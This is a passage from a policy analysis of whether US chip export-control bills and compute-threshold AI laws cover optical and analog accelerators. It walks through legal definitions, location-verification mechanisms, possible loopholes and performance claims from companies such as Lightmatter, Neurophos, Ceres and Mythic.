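On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed adding several chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) identifies them as the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the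 odds of enactment were good.

The final text was due within days. Its wording matters for optical and analog chips because the 2025 and 2026 definitions treat them differently.

### The definition of a covered product

The original bill covered three groups of products:

- integrated circuits under 3A090 or 3A001.z
- computers and other products under 4A090 or 4A003.z
- products under any classification number that is "a successor or substantially similar to" those numbers

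A chip can meet this definition only through its export classification. Suppose BIS decided that an analog accelerator had no "digital processing unit" and placed it in 3A991.p, a catch-all entry with much lighter controls than 3A090. The Chip Security Act would then cover it only if 3A991.p were "substantially similar" to 3A090, which would be a strange conclusion given that difference. The bill would therefore have the same gap as 3A090.

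The original list also leaves out 4A004.z, the entry for neural and optical computers that meet the performance limits in 4A090. Commerce could reasonably call it similar to 4A003.z, which covers conventional computers that meet those limits, but the company would have grounds to dispute that.

The June amendment changes the bill's coverage in two ways. It covers 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z (encryption products that also meet the advanced-chip limits) and "related .z" numbers, which include 3A001.z and 4A004.z. It also adds "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". The original bill's similarity test applied to classification numbers, whereas "items" refers to the goods themselves, so a chip could fall under the bill whatever its number.

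An optical accelerator that trained or served large models as fast as a restricted GPU would clearly be functionally equivalent to it. Slower chips are harder to classify because the amendment sets no threshold. An analog chip might run the same software as a GPU but, at a tenth of the speed, be no substitute for it. A company could also argue that Congress meant close variants of the listed products and would have mentioned optical or analog computing if it had wanted to include them. Commerce could settle most of these disputes by naming optical and analog accelerators in its final rule and setting a speed threshold for them.

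The remaining clauses narrow the definition. The amendment excludes three kinds of product:

- Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centers. This would release small analog chips for cameras or drones. A supplier of frontier-relevant compute could hardly use the exclusion, since its customers would be data centers.
- Microprocessors such as CPUs, unless they are GPUs "or similar products". A control processor sold separately from the optical chip it drives might qualify.
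- Network switch chips whose main function is routing traffic. This probably releases optical switches, though not an optical chip that does arithmetic.

Commerce must also "routinely modify" the definition, but only to keep it limited to data-center products. The clause does not direct Commerce to add new kinds of hardware, so any expansion would have to rely on the wording about functional equivalence.

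The Act also has a small drafting error. The exclusions apply to a "covered integrated circuit", while the duties apply to a "covered integrated circuit product". A court would probably treat the terms as the same.

### Chips in the United States and chips made abroad

Some hardware would escape the bill whether or not it is optical. The June amendment does not apply its requirements to chips inside the United States, so an American developer could fill a domestic data center with optical accelerators or GPUs without having to meet them. The bill also works through US export law, so, like 3A090, it would not reach chips that Chinese companies make without US technology.

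Foreign chips could also weaken the mandate by giving Commerce grounds to waive it. Each year Commerce would assess how foreign products compare with American ones. It could waive the bill's requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and if the department's other export powers had failed to deal with a "sufficient volume" of foreign products outside the rules. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

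A successful foreign optical industry could therefore help exempt ordinary American GPUs from location checks, but only if it produced competitive chips in large volumes. The waiver clause also refers to foreign *covered* products, so optical accelerators would count toward it only if Commerce had already accepted them as equivalent to the listed chips.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a draft from the year before, was stricter on this point. It would have let Commerce waive the requirements only after using a foreign direct product rule to extend US controls to chips made abroad.

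### Bandwidth as an alternative to counting arithmetic

According to Faisal, the AI OVERWATCH Act would block exports of chips comparable to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centers and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. NVIDIA, with White House support, lobbied to strip a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous defense package.

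A ban on chips "comparable to Blackwell" needs numerical thresholds. If those are TPP scores for chips with digital processing units, the ban will have the same gap as 3A090. Legislators can avoid that by using memory bandwidth (how fast a chip reads its memory) or interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips), since neither depends on how the chip multiplies. The 2022 version of 3A090 used interconnect bandwidth, and the January 2026 export licensing policy used memory bandwidth.

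Bandwidth limits would affect optical and analog chips very differently. A model with 100 billion one-byte weights uses every weight once to generate each token (word-piece) for one user. At 50 tokens per second, a processor that fetches the weights from memory each time needs 5,000 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. Most optical processors would have to fetch a large model's weights this way because they have far too few optical elements to hold them all at once, so a bandwidth limit would catch an optical chip fast enough to compete.

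An analog in-memory chip has to move only the intermediate results. If the model has 100 layers and passes 10,000 one-byte values between them, that is 1 megabyte per token, or 0.05 gigabytes per second at the same speed. Attention adds to this because the hardware must also read stored results from earlier in the text, and serving many users multiplies the traffic. Even so, an analog system could do a lot of inference while staying under a limit written for GPUs.

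A definition triggered by either TPP or bandwidth, with analog operations counted in TPP, would cover both kinds of chip. A definition based on bandwidth alone would miss the analog designs that stand to gain the most from storing weights in place.

### What a location check needs from a chip

The June amendment lists inspections, company attestations and "ping-based" location checks as acceptable mechanisms, and lets Commerce approve others. A ping-based check works as follows:

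1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the device a random number.
2. The device combines the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The server confirms that the right key produced the reply, and measures how long the reply took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the device and the server.

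Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the device is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen could not reply to a landmark in Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds, even over a perfectly straight link. Its owner could make the chip look farther away by adding delay, but could not make it look closer.

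The check works only if the key stays inside the chip. Anyone who copied the key could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the pings while the accelerator ran in Shenzhen. The device also has to respond quickly, because each millisecond of processing adds 150 kilometers to the maximum distance.

Signed firmware protects the process from changes to the device's own software. When the device starts, permanent code checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's digital signature. The device can then use its key to sign a fingerprint of the firmware and send it to a server, a process engineers call remote attestation. (The attestations in the bill are something else: periodic statements by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for.)

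The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Faisal reports that NVIDIA has since announced it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. This suggests that large suppliers can comply, but it doesn't show that a small optical company could do so as cheaply. NVIDIA's requirement also doesn't affect other companies' chips.

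### Where an optical or analog accelerator could keep the key

None of these steps involves neural-network arithmetic. Designers could add a protected key and a signature check to the digital circuits that an optical accelerator already needs. The network connection normally runs through the host server, as it does for a GPU.

The location of the key determines what the check can prove:

| Place for the key | What a valid reply shows | Main weakness |
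|---|---|---|
| Digital control die in the accelerator's package | The package is near the landmark | The company has to design it into the chip |
| Separate security chip on the circuit board | The board is near the landmark | Someone could move the accelerator to another board |
| Host server | The server is near the landmark | Someone could unplug the accelerator card |

The control die is the best place for the key, but an optical accelerator is still easier to separate from its key than a GPU is. In a GPU, the key and the arithmetic can share one piece of silicon. A photonic die has no use for its own key and responds to whatever electronics drive it, so a smuggler with enough engineering skill could build a replacement for the control die. That would be very hard if thousands of fine connections joined the two dies inside one package, but much easier if the optics had their own package.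 Packaging the optics separately also helps a company avoid 3A090.

A designer can reduce the risk by making the optics depend on the control die. Optical and analog components vary from one chip to the next, so each accelerator needs its own calibration data to produce accurate results. If the control die stores that data in encrypted form, anyone who replaces the die would have to recalibrate the chip from scratch. This would slow a smuggler down but would not stop a well-equipped laboratory.

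Commerce might not require any of this. Under its rules of construction, the amendment does not direct Commerce to mandate a location check that requires physical changes to hardware, or a mechanism that could hinder the chip's function, such as a kill switch. An optical accelerator without a protected key could comply through software on its server or through inspections.

Inspections are the easiest mechanism to apply to unusual hardware, because an inspector only needs a serial number and a list. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, so operators who know the schedule could move chips of any kind before the inspectors arrive. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its rule.

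### What would remain unmetered

A location check shows where an accelerator is, but not how much computing it has done or whether it was training a model. Nobody can put a counter on the light in a waveguide or the current in a memory array, but the digital circuits around them could keep a fairly good count of the computing done.

Every pass through an analog array starts with a command to the input converters. On the 256 × 256 array from the previous section, a trillion recorded passes would mean about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. This estimate would be too high if part of the array sat idle, and too low if the light went through several layers before reaching a converter, but a regulator who knew the design could correct for both.

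Distinguishing training from inference would take more information. On hardware that trains in place, frequent small changes to the weights would strongly suggest training. If a digital computer instead calculated the updates and occasionally rewrote the array, the activity at the control die would look more like that of an inference chip receiving new versions of a model.

The Chip Security Act would not require such a meter in the near future for any chip. The original text required Commerce to examine "workload verification methods", but the June amendment dropped that phrase. The amended bill still allows Commerce to study other methods of preventing unauthorized use. An optical chip's lack of ordinary instructions would therefore hardly matter for the first generation of mechanisms, though it would start to matter if Congress returned to metering.

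### Laws that count training operations

Some laws regulate AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Integers are whole numbers and floating-point numbers are the computer version of scientific notation, so an analog chip that multiplies a voltage by a conductance is performing neither kind of operation.

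On a very literal reading, a developer could leave analog multiplications out of the total. Suppose training a model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations and analog arrays do 90 percent of them. The digital hardware does the remaining 2 × 10²⁵, which is below the California threshold but above the European one. The arrays would have to do at least 95 percent to bring the digital total below both.

This argument is weaker than the one about 3A090. Both laws use operations to measure the size of a training run, and the numbers entering and leaving an analog array are digital anyway. A regulator can estimate the total from the model's size and its training data, at about six operations per weight for each token in a standard model. Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 33 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, whether it runs on GPUs, optical chips or analog memory arrays.

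The estimate should be lower for sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token, but this is equally true on GPUs. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as having high-impact capabilities. A developer who relied on analog arithmetic to stay under the threshold would still have to explain why its model should be treated differently from equally capable models that are regulated.

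## Lightmatter, Neurophos and Ceres: American optical processors

Whether these laws cover optical chips matters only if someone can build one that competes with GPUs. The most complete optical processor with published results comes from Lightmatter, a California company that three MIT researchers founded in 2017. Its engineers described it in "Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration", published in *Nature* in April 2025. Lightmatter now concentrates on optical links between conventional chips. Two younger American companies, Neurophos and Ceres, are still developing optical processors and promise speeds tens to thousands of times higher.

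### How Lightmatter's processor works

The processor has six chips in one package. Four are photonic, and each multiplies a list of 128 inputs by a 128 × 128 matrix. The other two are digital control chips. The package contains 1 million photonic components and 50 billion transistors, according to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*. Photonic components are sensitive to temperature, so dedicated circuits have to keep them all stable.

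Electronics also do part of the arithmetic. According to *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025), light distributes the inputs across each chip, and electronic circuits apply the weights and add up the results. Lightmatter's 2020 prototype relied more on optics and used a mesh of interferometers to do the multiplication.

The processor uses a number format called adaptive block floating point (ABFP). An ordinary floating-point number carries its own scale factor, so a computer can handle very large and very small values together. Analog circuits have a fixed range, so ABFP gives each block of numbers a shared scale factor. A block containing 6, 3 and −1.5 becomes 1, 0.5 and −0.25, and digital circuits multiply the result by 6 afterward. The weakness is that one very large number squeezes the rest of its block into a small part of the range.

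The output needs similar care, because a sum of 128 products can be much larger than any single product. Suppose the output converter has 256 steps between −128 and 128, but most sums fall between −8 and 8. Those sums use only 16 of the steps. Lightmatter amplifies the signal before it reaches the converter, then divides the result digitally by the same factor. With a gain of 8, the same sums spread over 128 steps, but the converter cuts off anything beyond ±16.

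Lightmatter ran several neural networks on the processor, including the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. It also ran NanoGPT, a small text generator, on a collection of Shakespeare's writing. All are tiny by current standards. The company says accuracy approached that of 32-bit digital hardware without retraining for the chip. However, heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* reports that the processor reached 90 percent of a conventional processor's accuracy on image classification but just under 30 percent on natural-language questions.

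### Speed, power and TPP

The processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 0.82 trillion operations per second (TOPS) per watt.

Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher at the University of Jena who was not involved in the work, told heise online that the processor was three times faster than NVIDIA's A100 GPU and ten times more efficient. He was probably comparing it with the A100's ordinary 32-bit speed of 19.5 TOPS. But neural networks usually run at 16 bits or fewer, and *Metadevices that compute* (2026) lists the A100 at 312 TOPS and 0.78 TOPS per watt at 16 bits. At that precision, the A100, released in 2020, is nearly five times faster than the optical processor and about equally efficient.

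Lightmatter's photographs show eight processors in a server and eight servers in a rack. A full rack therefore does about 4.2 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly as many as one Rubin GPU.

The processor's TPP depends on how Lightmatter counted operations. The four photonic chips perform 65,536 MACs on each pass, so 65.5 TOPS means a billion passes per second if the company counted each MAC as one operation, or half that if it counted each MAC as two.

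The evidence points both ways. In Ramey (2020), *Silicon Photonics for Artificial Intelligence Acceleration*, Lightmatter credited its prototype's 64 × 64 array with about 8,000 operations per pass, or two per MAC. But the prototype already ran at 1 gigahertz, and it would be odd for its successor to run at half the speed. The two possibilities are:

- Two operations per MAC: TPP = 65.5 × 16 = 1,048
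- One operation per MAC: TPP = 2 × 65.5 × 16 = 2,096

The lower figure is below every threshold in 3A090. At the higher figure, the processor would need a performance density of at least 3.2 to be covered. Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that each photonic chip measures 14 × 24.96 millimeters, which comes to about 1,400 square millimeters for all four. The control dies line up vertically with the photonic chips and probably have a similar total area. If the control dies use non-planar transistors, the processor's performance density is about 1.5. If they use planar transistors, it has no performance density.

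Lightmatter's processor is probably outside the rule because it is slow, whether or not the rule covers optical arithmetic. Matching the TPP of one Rubin GPU would take 67 to 134 of them.

Advertising could change the calculation, because exporters must use the highest speed a manufacturer claims. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* advertises 262 trillion operations per watt for the processor, which the company calls Envise. That is more than 300 times the efficiency implied by the published speed and power. The figure is also four times the published speed of 65.5 trillion operations per second, so the company may have put the wrong unit on a figure for total speed.

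### The move to optical links

Lightmatter opened its account of the processor by saying that today's problem is connecting millions of chips, and that it is fully committed to solving it. Its main product line is now Passage, which carries data between processors as light. The company's roadmap lists new versions of Passage for 2026, 2027 and 2028, and a "full photonic stack" that includes optical computing for 2030 or later.

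Optical links are useful because doubling a chip's length and width quadruples its area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge available for connections. Bunandar concludes in *Passage M1000* (2025) that AI chips need more than 100 times their current bandwidth. The M1000 puts a photonic layer underneath the processors so that data can leave from the whole surface of a chip, and it carries up to 114 terabits (about 14 terabytes) per second.

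Salience Labs, a British company that also started out developing an optical processor, now makes optical switches. These send a light signal directly from one fiber to another, whereas a conventional switch converts it to electricity and back. *Salience Labs raises $125M for optical AI switches, then expands in California* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company showed a 64-port switch in September 2026 and then raised $125 million from investors including AMD and Intel's venture arms. Salience hasn't named a customer, and its planned 128- and 256-port switches have no release date. PsiQuantum, a quantum computing company, has entered the same market with an eight-port prototype, according to *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026).

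Investors have put far more money into links than into optical processors. Lightmatter has raised $850 million, the link companies Lumilens and Celestial have raised more than $700 million and $520 million, and Salience's latest round brings the total to about $2.2 billion. The processor companies Neurophos and Ceres have announced $183 million between them, about a twelfth as much. The comparison is rough because some of Lightmatter's money paid for its processor.

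This makes an optical escape from chip controls less likely in the next few years. Buyers of optical links still need GPUs or other digital accelerators, and the engineers who know the most about photonic computing are helping to make those accelerators more valuable.

But better links could weaken the controls in another way. Because 3A090 applies to each chip separately, a buyer who cannot get a Rubin GPU could combine about 30 chips just below the threshold, and fast optical links would make that cluster more useful. BIS removed the data-transfer condition from 3A090 in 2023, and the June version of the Chip Security Act excludes network switches. A regulator worried about optics should therefore examine links at least as closely as optical arithmetic.

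Lightmatter's link business also builds manufacturing capacity. The company has partnerships with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and the packaging company Amkor for high-volume production. If it returns to optical processors in the 2030s, it will already have suppliers who can make photonic chips in large numbers.

### Neurophos and its very small modulators

Neurophos, a company in Austin, Texas, that grew out of research at Duke University, is trying to fit far more optical elements on a chip than Lightmatter, whose photonic chips measure about 350 square millimeters and hold 16,384 weights each. Neurophos uses a metasurface, a layer of structures so small that their shape controls how light reflects. An electric field changes the material's optical properties, so the same surface can represent different weights.

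Neurophos says its modulators are 10,000 times smaller than existing photonic elements, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That would allow a 1,024 × 1,024 array, which holds about a million weights. xpu.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* (2026) argues that photonics offers little gain over digital electronics without an array of roughly this size, and notes that the company has kept the details of its metasurface secret.

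Neurophos's planned server has eight optical modules running at 56 gigahertz. The company claims the server will perform 2,000 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second while drawing 10 kilowatts. Each module would therefore perform 250 quadrillion operations per second, giving it a TPP of 250,000 × 4 = 1,000,000, about seven times that of a Rubin GPU. A single 1,024 × 1,024 array at 56 gigahertz would perform only 117 quadrillion, so each module would need at least two arrays.

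If these figures were accurate and the servers could sustain them, twenty-two servers would match the TPP of 1 percent of Colossus 2 while using about 220 kilowatts, compared with about 9.5 megawatts for that share of Colossus 2. An inspector looking for large power supplies or cooling systems would have a much harder job.

The claimed performance falls sharply at higher precision. xpu.pub gives the server's 16-bit speed as 1.6 quadrillion operations per second, less than half that of a single Rubin GPU. A developer could use the server for 4-bit inference, but any step that needed 16 bits would run very slowly.

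Neurophos raised $110 million in January 2026, in a round that was led by Gates Frontier and included Microsoft's venture fund. Cooley's *Neurophos Secures $110 Million Series A* (2026) puts the company's total funding at $118 million. Neurophos planned to let potential customers evaluate its first hardware during 2026 and to release commercial systems later, according to *Neurophos raises $110M for photonic chips based around metamaterial modulators* (2026). Its performance figures are still targets for a future product, while Lightmatter's describe a working processor.

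### Ceres: streaming the weights as light

Ceres, based in Berkeley, California, was called Opticore until December 2026, when it announced $65 million in new funding. Its 256 × 256 processor uses 512 modulators rather than one for each of its 65,536 cells. Half of the modulators encode the inputs as rapidly changing light signals, and the other half encode the weights in the same way. Each cell combines one input signal with one weight signal.

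The cell multiplies by making the two beams interfere and sending the mixed light to a pair of photodetectors. If the beams have amplitudes *x* and *w*, one detector receives light in proportion to (*x* + *w*)² and the other in proportion to (*x* − *w*)². Subtracting the second from the first leaves 4*xw*, which is proportional to the product. The cell adds up successive products, and a converter then reads the total.

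Wheatley (2026), in *Silicon photonics startup Ceres raises $65M to accelerate AI inference*, reports that each Ceres cell performs 1,000 multiply-accumulate operations per conversion, so the converters can run at about 20 megahertz. Slow converters use much less power than fast ones.

In *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the team reported using the method to multiply numbers at 128 billion per second with about 6 bits of accuracy. Distortion at that speed initially caused an average error of 10 percent. The team reduced this to 4 percent by measuring how its equipment distorted each frequency and adjusting the signals in advance. With a single-layer network, the system then recognized 92.2 percent of 102 handwritten digits, compared with 95.1 percent for a digital computer.

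Two months later, *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger experiment, with 6-bit accuracy across 256 × 100 channels and a total speed of 1,000 to 6,000 TOPS. The team also used the hardware to generate accurate text with a language model of 500 million parameters. But the system had only 64 transmitters, and feeding all the channels with independent data would take 356. The total speed therefore seems to combine channels that the team did not run all at once.

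Such totals are common in this field. *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues, 2026) describes another optical system with a projected speed of 262 TOPS, but in the experiments researchers drove one input modulator and one weight modulator and switched them from path to path.

Ceres's commercial claims are harder to reconcile. Hart (2026), in *Ceres Raises $65M to Build Light-Based AI Chips*, gives the chip's power as about 70 watts. GeekRadar's *Ceres puts light to work in an AI chip* (2026) quotes 250 TOPS per watt from the company's website, which would mean about 17,500 TOPS in total. But at 1,000 MACs per conversion and 20 megahertz, each cell performs 20 billion MACs per second, which gives about 2,600 TOPS for the whole chip. Reaching 17,500 TOPS would require a signal rate of about 134 megahertz.

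The laboratory system came close to that rate with modulators made of thin-film lithium niobate, a material that handles very fast signals well. Ceres promises a silicon photonic product that ordinary chip factories can make, but it has not published measurements showing that such a product can run as fast.

| Processor | Basis | Speed (TOPS) | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | Working processor | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 or 2,096 |
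| Ceres team's laboratory system | Experiment, with channels added together | 1,000–6,000 | 6 | 6,000–36,000 |
| Ceres chip | Company's converter figures | about 2,600 | 8 (assumed) | about 21,000 |
| Ceres chip | Claimed efficiency × reported power | 17,500 | 8 (assumed) | 140,000 |
| Neurophos module | Company claim | 250,000 | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | Manufacturer's specification | 17,500 | 8 | 140,000 |

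Every Ceres and Neurophos figure in the table exceeds the 4,800 threshold. These companies can avoid 3A090 only if BIS accepts that optical arithmetic does not count. The lower estimate for Ceres's chip is almost exactly at the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review of exports to China, so a small difference in clock speed or bit length could change how BIS treats a license application.

Ceres plans to demonstrate a language model on its hardware in March 2027, let partners evaluate chips in early 2028 and begin volume production in late 2028. If the largest data centers keep doubling in capacity every seven months, they will be about ten times larger by then.

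### Supplying a fast array with data

An array reaches its peak speed only if it always has numbers to multiply, which is very hard to ensure for one as fast as Neurophos's. With 1,000 8-bit inputs per pass and 56 billion passes per second, the array takes in 56 terabytes of data per second, while the high-bandwidth memory on a Rubin GPU supplies 22. Even 4-bit inputs would require 28 terabytes per second, and the results come out at a similar rate.

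Designers can reduce this traffic by sending the same inputs through several arrays that hold different weights, and by keeping intermediate results in memory on the chip. But that memory has to be large and extremely fast, and each access uses energy.

A 1,000 × 1,000 array also has to load new weights constantly, because it holds only a millionth of the weights in a model with 1 trillion parameters. At 8 bits per weight, each full load is 1 megabyte, which takes 45 nanoseconds to arrive at 22 terabytes per second. In that time, the array could have made more than 2,500 passes.

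How much this matters depends on the number of tokens the system processes together:

- For one user, each set of weights handles one token. The array works for 18 trillionths of a second and then waits for more weights, so it is busy 0.04 percent of the time.
- With 250 users, it is busy about 10 percent of the time, even if it loads the next set of weights while computing.
- Only with about 2,500 tokens at once can the memory keep up.

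A GPU faces the same limit when it serves few users, but its arithmetic is slower, so less of its capacity sits idle. An extremely fast optical array suits long prompts because it can process their thousands of tokens together. Training also uses large batches, but it requires more precision than these companies have shown.

Ceres's design has a milder version of the problem. Its 512 modulators need about 10 terabytes per second at 20 gigahertz and 8 bits, which a Rubin GPU's memory can supply. At 134 gigahertz, they would need 69 terabytes per second. Each weight signal can serve 256 lists of inputs at once, but with a single user only one list contains useful data, so 255 of every 256 cells do no useful computation.

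### What conversion costs

Larger arrays need fewer conversions per MAC. Lightmatter's 64 × 64 prototype needed 64 input and 64 output conversions for 4,096 MACs, or one conversion for every 32 MACs. A 1,000 × 1,000 array needs 2,000 conversions for a million MACs, or one for every 500.

If each conversion takes 5 picojoules (5 trillionths of a joule), the converters alone would limit the small array to 12.8 TOPS per watt and the large one to 200. Neurophos claims 200 TOPS per watt for its entire server, so its converters would have to use much less than 5 picojoules per conversion to leave any power for lasers, memory and digital processing. Using 4-bit numbers helps because less precise converters need less energy.

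Higher precision also takes more energy in the rest of the optical system. Morison and colleagues modeled designs that combine many wavelengths of light, and included the power used by lasers, amplifiers, modulators and converters. The best designs achieved 3.9 TOPS per watt at 2 bits, 1.4 at 4 bits and only 0.24 at 6 bits. By comparison, the figures xpu.pub gives for NVIDIA's GB200 system work out to about 8 TOPS per watt for each GPU at 4 bits. The model does not apply directly to Ceres or Neurophos, whose designs differ, but it shows that an optical advantage can disappear when engineers count the power used by every component.

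### Why a hundredfold gain shrinks

Ceres says its technology is up to 100 times more energy-efficient than conventional electronic processors, but it hasn't named the processor it compared against. Dividing its claimed 250 TOPS per watt by 100 gives 2.5 TOPS per watt, which is close to the efficiency of an H100 running 8-bit numbers at its full power of 700 watts. Compared with a GB200 running 4-bit numbers, Ceres's technology would be about 30 times more efficient.

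Even a true hundredfold gain would apply only to the work that the optical core takes over. If matrix arithmetic accounts for half of a system's energy use, making it 100 times more efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 50.5, since the other half stays the same:

| Share of energy used by matrix arithmetic | Gain for the whole system |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.0 times |
| 80 percent | 4.8 times |
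| 90 percent | 9.2 times |
| 99 percent | 50 times |

Lightmatter's chief executive, Nicholas Harris, writes in the company's account of its processor that memory access and data movement use at least as much energy as computation. If so, making arithmetic a hundred times more efficient would at most double the efficiency of the whole system. The company's 2020 prototype had the same limitation. Ramey reported that most of its power went into moving data.

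Published comparisons are rarely conclusive because researchers count different parts of the system. Some leave out the lasers, and others count only the optical core. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) calls the overhead of converters and memory a "system tax" and argues that it determines whether a design is useful. The simulation in *LightMat-HP* (2026), which included electronic components, needed about 100 photonic cores to match the energy efficiency of an RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming GPU from 2021.

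A twofold energy saving would still be commercially valuable, because a data center with a fixed power supply could do twice as much work. But it would not be enough to hide a frontier-scale cluster in an ordinary office building, or to make up for losing access to several generations of GPUs.

### The parts that still need advanced factories

Hart reports that Ceres uses a 180-nanometer process, a technology from around 1999 that many factories can provide. Lightmatter's 2020 prototype used a 90-nanometer process for its optics. Export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment would do little to stop a country from producing the optical part of an accelerator.

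The electronics use more advanced processes than the optics. The same Lightmatter prototype had a 14-nanometer control chip, which held the weights, applied the nonlinear functions and managed the converters. Its successor has 50 billion transistors, well over half as many as an H100, so it probably also uses an advanced process. Even optical links need such chips. TrendForce (2025) reports that Celestial uses TSMC's 4- and 5-nanometer processes for the circuits that send and receive data. An entrepreneur interviewed by imec, a Belgian chip research center, describes the same division, with advanced processes for the electronics and older ones for the optics.

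A faster optical core increases this dependence because it needs faster converters and more on-chip memory. A company could build the electronics in an older process, but they would take up more space and use more power, which would reduce the savings from computing with light.

The accelerator would also need high-bandwidth memory, another controlled part. Micron, one of the three companies that make it, has invested in Ceres. Hart cites analysts at the Yole Group who expect photonic processors to work alongside GPUs. If they are right, a customer would need GPUs as well. A buyer who obtained Ceres's photonic chips without any of these other parts could multiply matrices very quickly but would have nowhere to store the model.

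## Mythic, EnCharge and IBM: analog computing inside memory

Unlike optical processors, analog in-memory chips can hold a model's weights in the arrays that multiply them, so in principle they can do without high-bandwidth memory. Older factories can make some of them. Two California companies, Mythic and EnCharge AI, have developed such chips for cameras, laptops and other small devices. IBM has studied in detail how well language models would run on them.

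### How the chips store and add numbers

Mythic stores each weight in a cell of flash memory, the same kind that phones use to store files. The cell traps electric charge, and the amount of charge determines how easily current flows through it. A converter reads the combined current of many cells. According to Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026), each cell in Mythic's next chips will hold up to 8 bits, or 256 levels, and pass a few nanoamps. If the 256 levels span 5 nanoamps, neighboring levels differ by only 0.02 nanoamps, so a little noise or a slight error in writing the cell changes the weight.

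EnCharge adds charges instead of currents. Each bit of a weight sits in an ordinary digital memory cell next to a small capacitor. The circuit charges the capacitor only if the weight bit and the input bit are both 1, then connects all the capacitors in a column. If three of four equal capacitors hold 1 volt, the shared voltage settles at 0.75 volts, which a converter reads as 3. Digital circuits combine the results for the different bits.

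The main analog error in this design comes from mismatched capacitors. One that is 1 percent too large counts as 1.01 instead of 1. But a capacitor's value depends mostly on its shape, which factories control well. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) traces the approach to a 2017 advance in the Princeton laboratory of Naveen Verma, now EnCharge's chief executive.

IBM's research chips use phase-change memory. Heat switches a speck of material between an ordered state that conducts well and a disordered state that conducts poorly, and a mixture of the two gives a value in between. As with flash, a converter reads the combined current. The chip writes each cell, reads it back and corrects it several times, but some error always remains. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) used a 64-core IBM chip as its reference, and this error was the chip's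 largest source of noise. The cells also drift, conducting less over time. Scaling up the chip's outputs can correct for the average drift, but not for differences between cells.

### Mythic's first chips and its near-failure

Mythic launched its current chip, the M1076, in 2021. According to Mythic's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2021), the chip performs up to 25 trillion operations per second (TOPS), holds 80 million weights and typically draws 3 to 4 watts. Its uses include security cameras, drones and factory inspection. Mythic's previous chip was made with a 40-nanometer process, which is far behind the leading edge.

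IEEE's *Feed Your Mind* confirms that the M1076's weights and converters are 8-bit, so its TPP is 25 × 8 = 200, an eighth of the lowest threshold in 3A090. Each of its 76 tiles contains a small digital processor, so the chip has "digital processing units" on any reading of the rule and falls outside it only because its TPP is too low.

In November 2022, Mythic seemed to have run out of cash after raising $165.2 million (Manners, 2022, *Mythic strapped for cash*). Mythic's vice president of engineering wrote that this happened "before we could get to revenue." The company was ten years old and already had a working chip, which suggests that finding customers was at least as hard as making the technology work.

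Investors rescued Mythic with $13 million in March 2023, bringing its total funding to $178 million, according to EIS's *Mythic revived* (2023). Mythic then expected its next series, the M2000, to approach production in 2024, but in 2026 it was still offering the M1076.

Mythic's new chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, who used to run NVIDIA's automotive business, has since rebuilt the company's architecture and software. In December 2025, Mythic raised another $125 million from investors including Honda and Lockheed Martin. Ozcelik planned to send a new accelerator design to the factory during 2026, according to Image Sensors World's *Mythic image sensor* (2026). He said that to compete with NVIDIA in data centers, Mythic's advantage "has to be at least one hundred times, hopefully more."

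### Mythic's hundredfold claim

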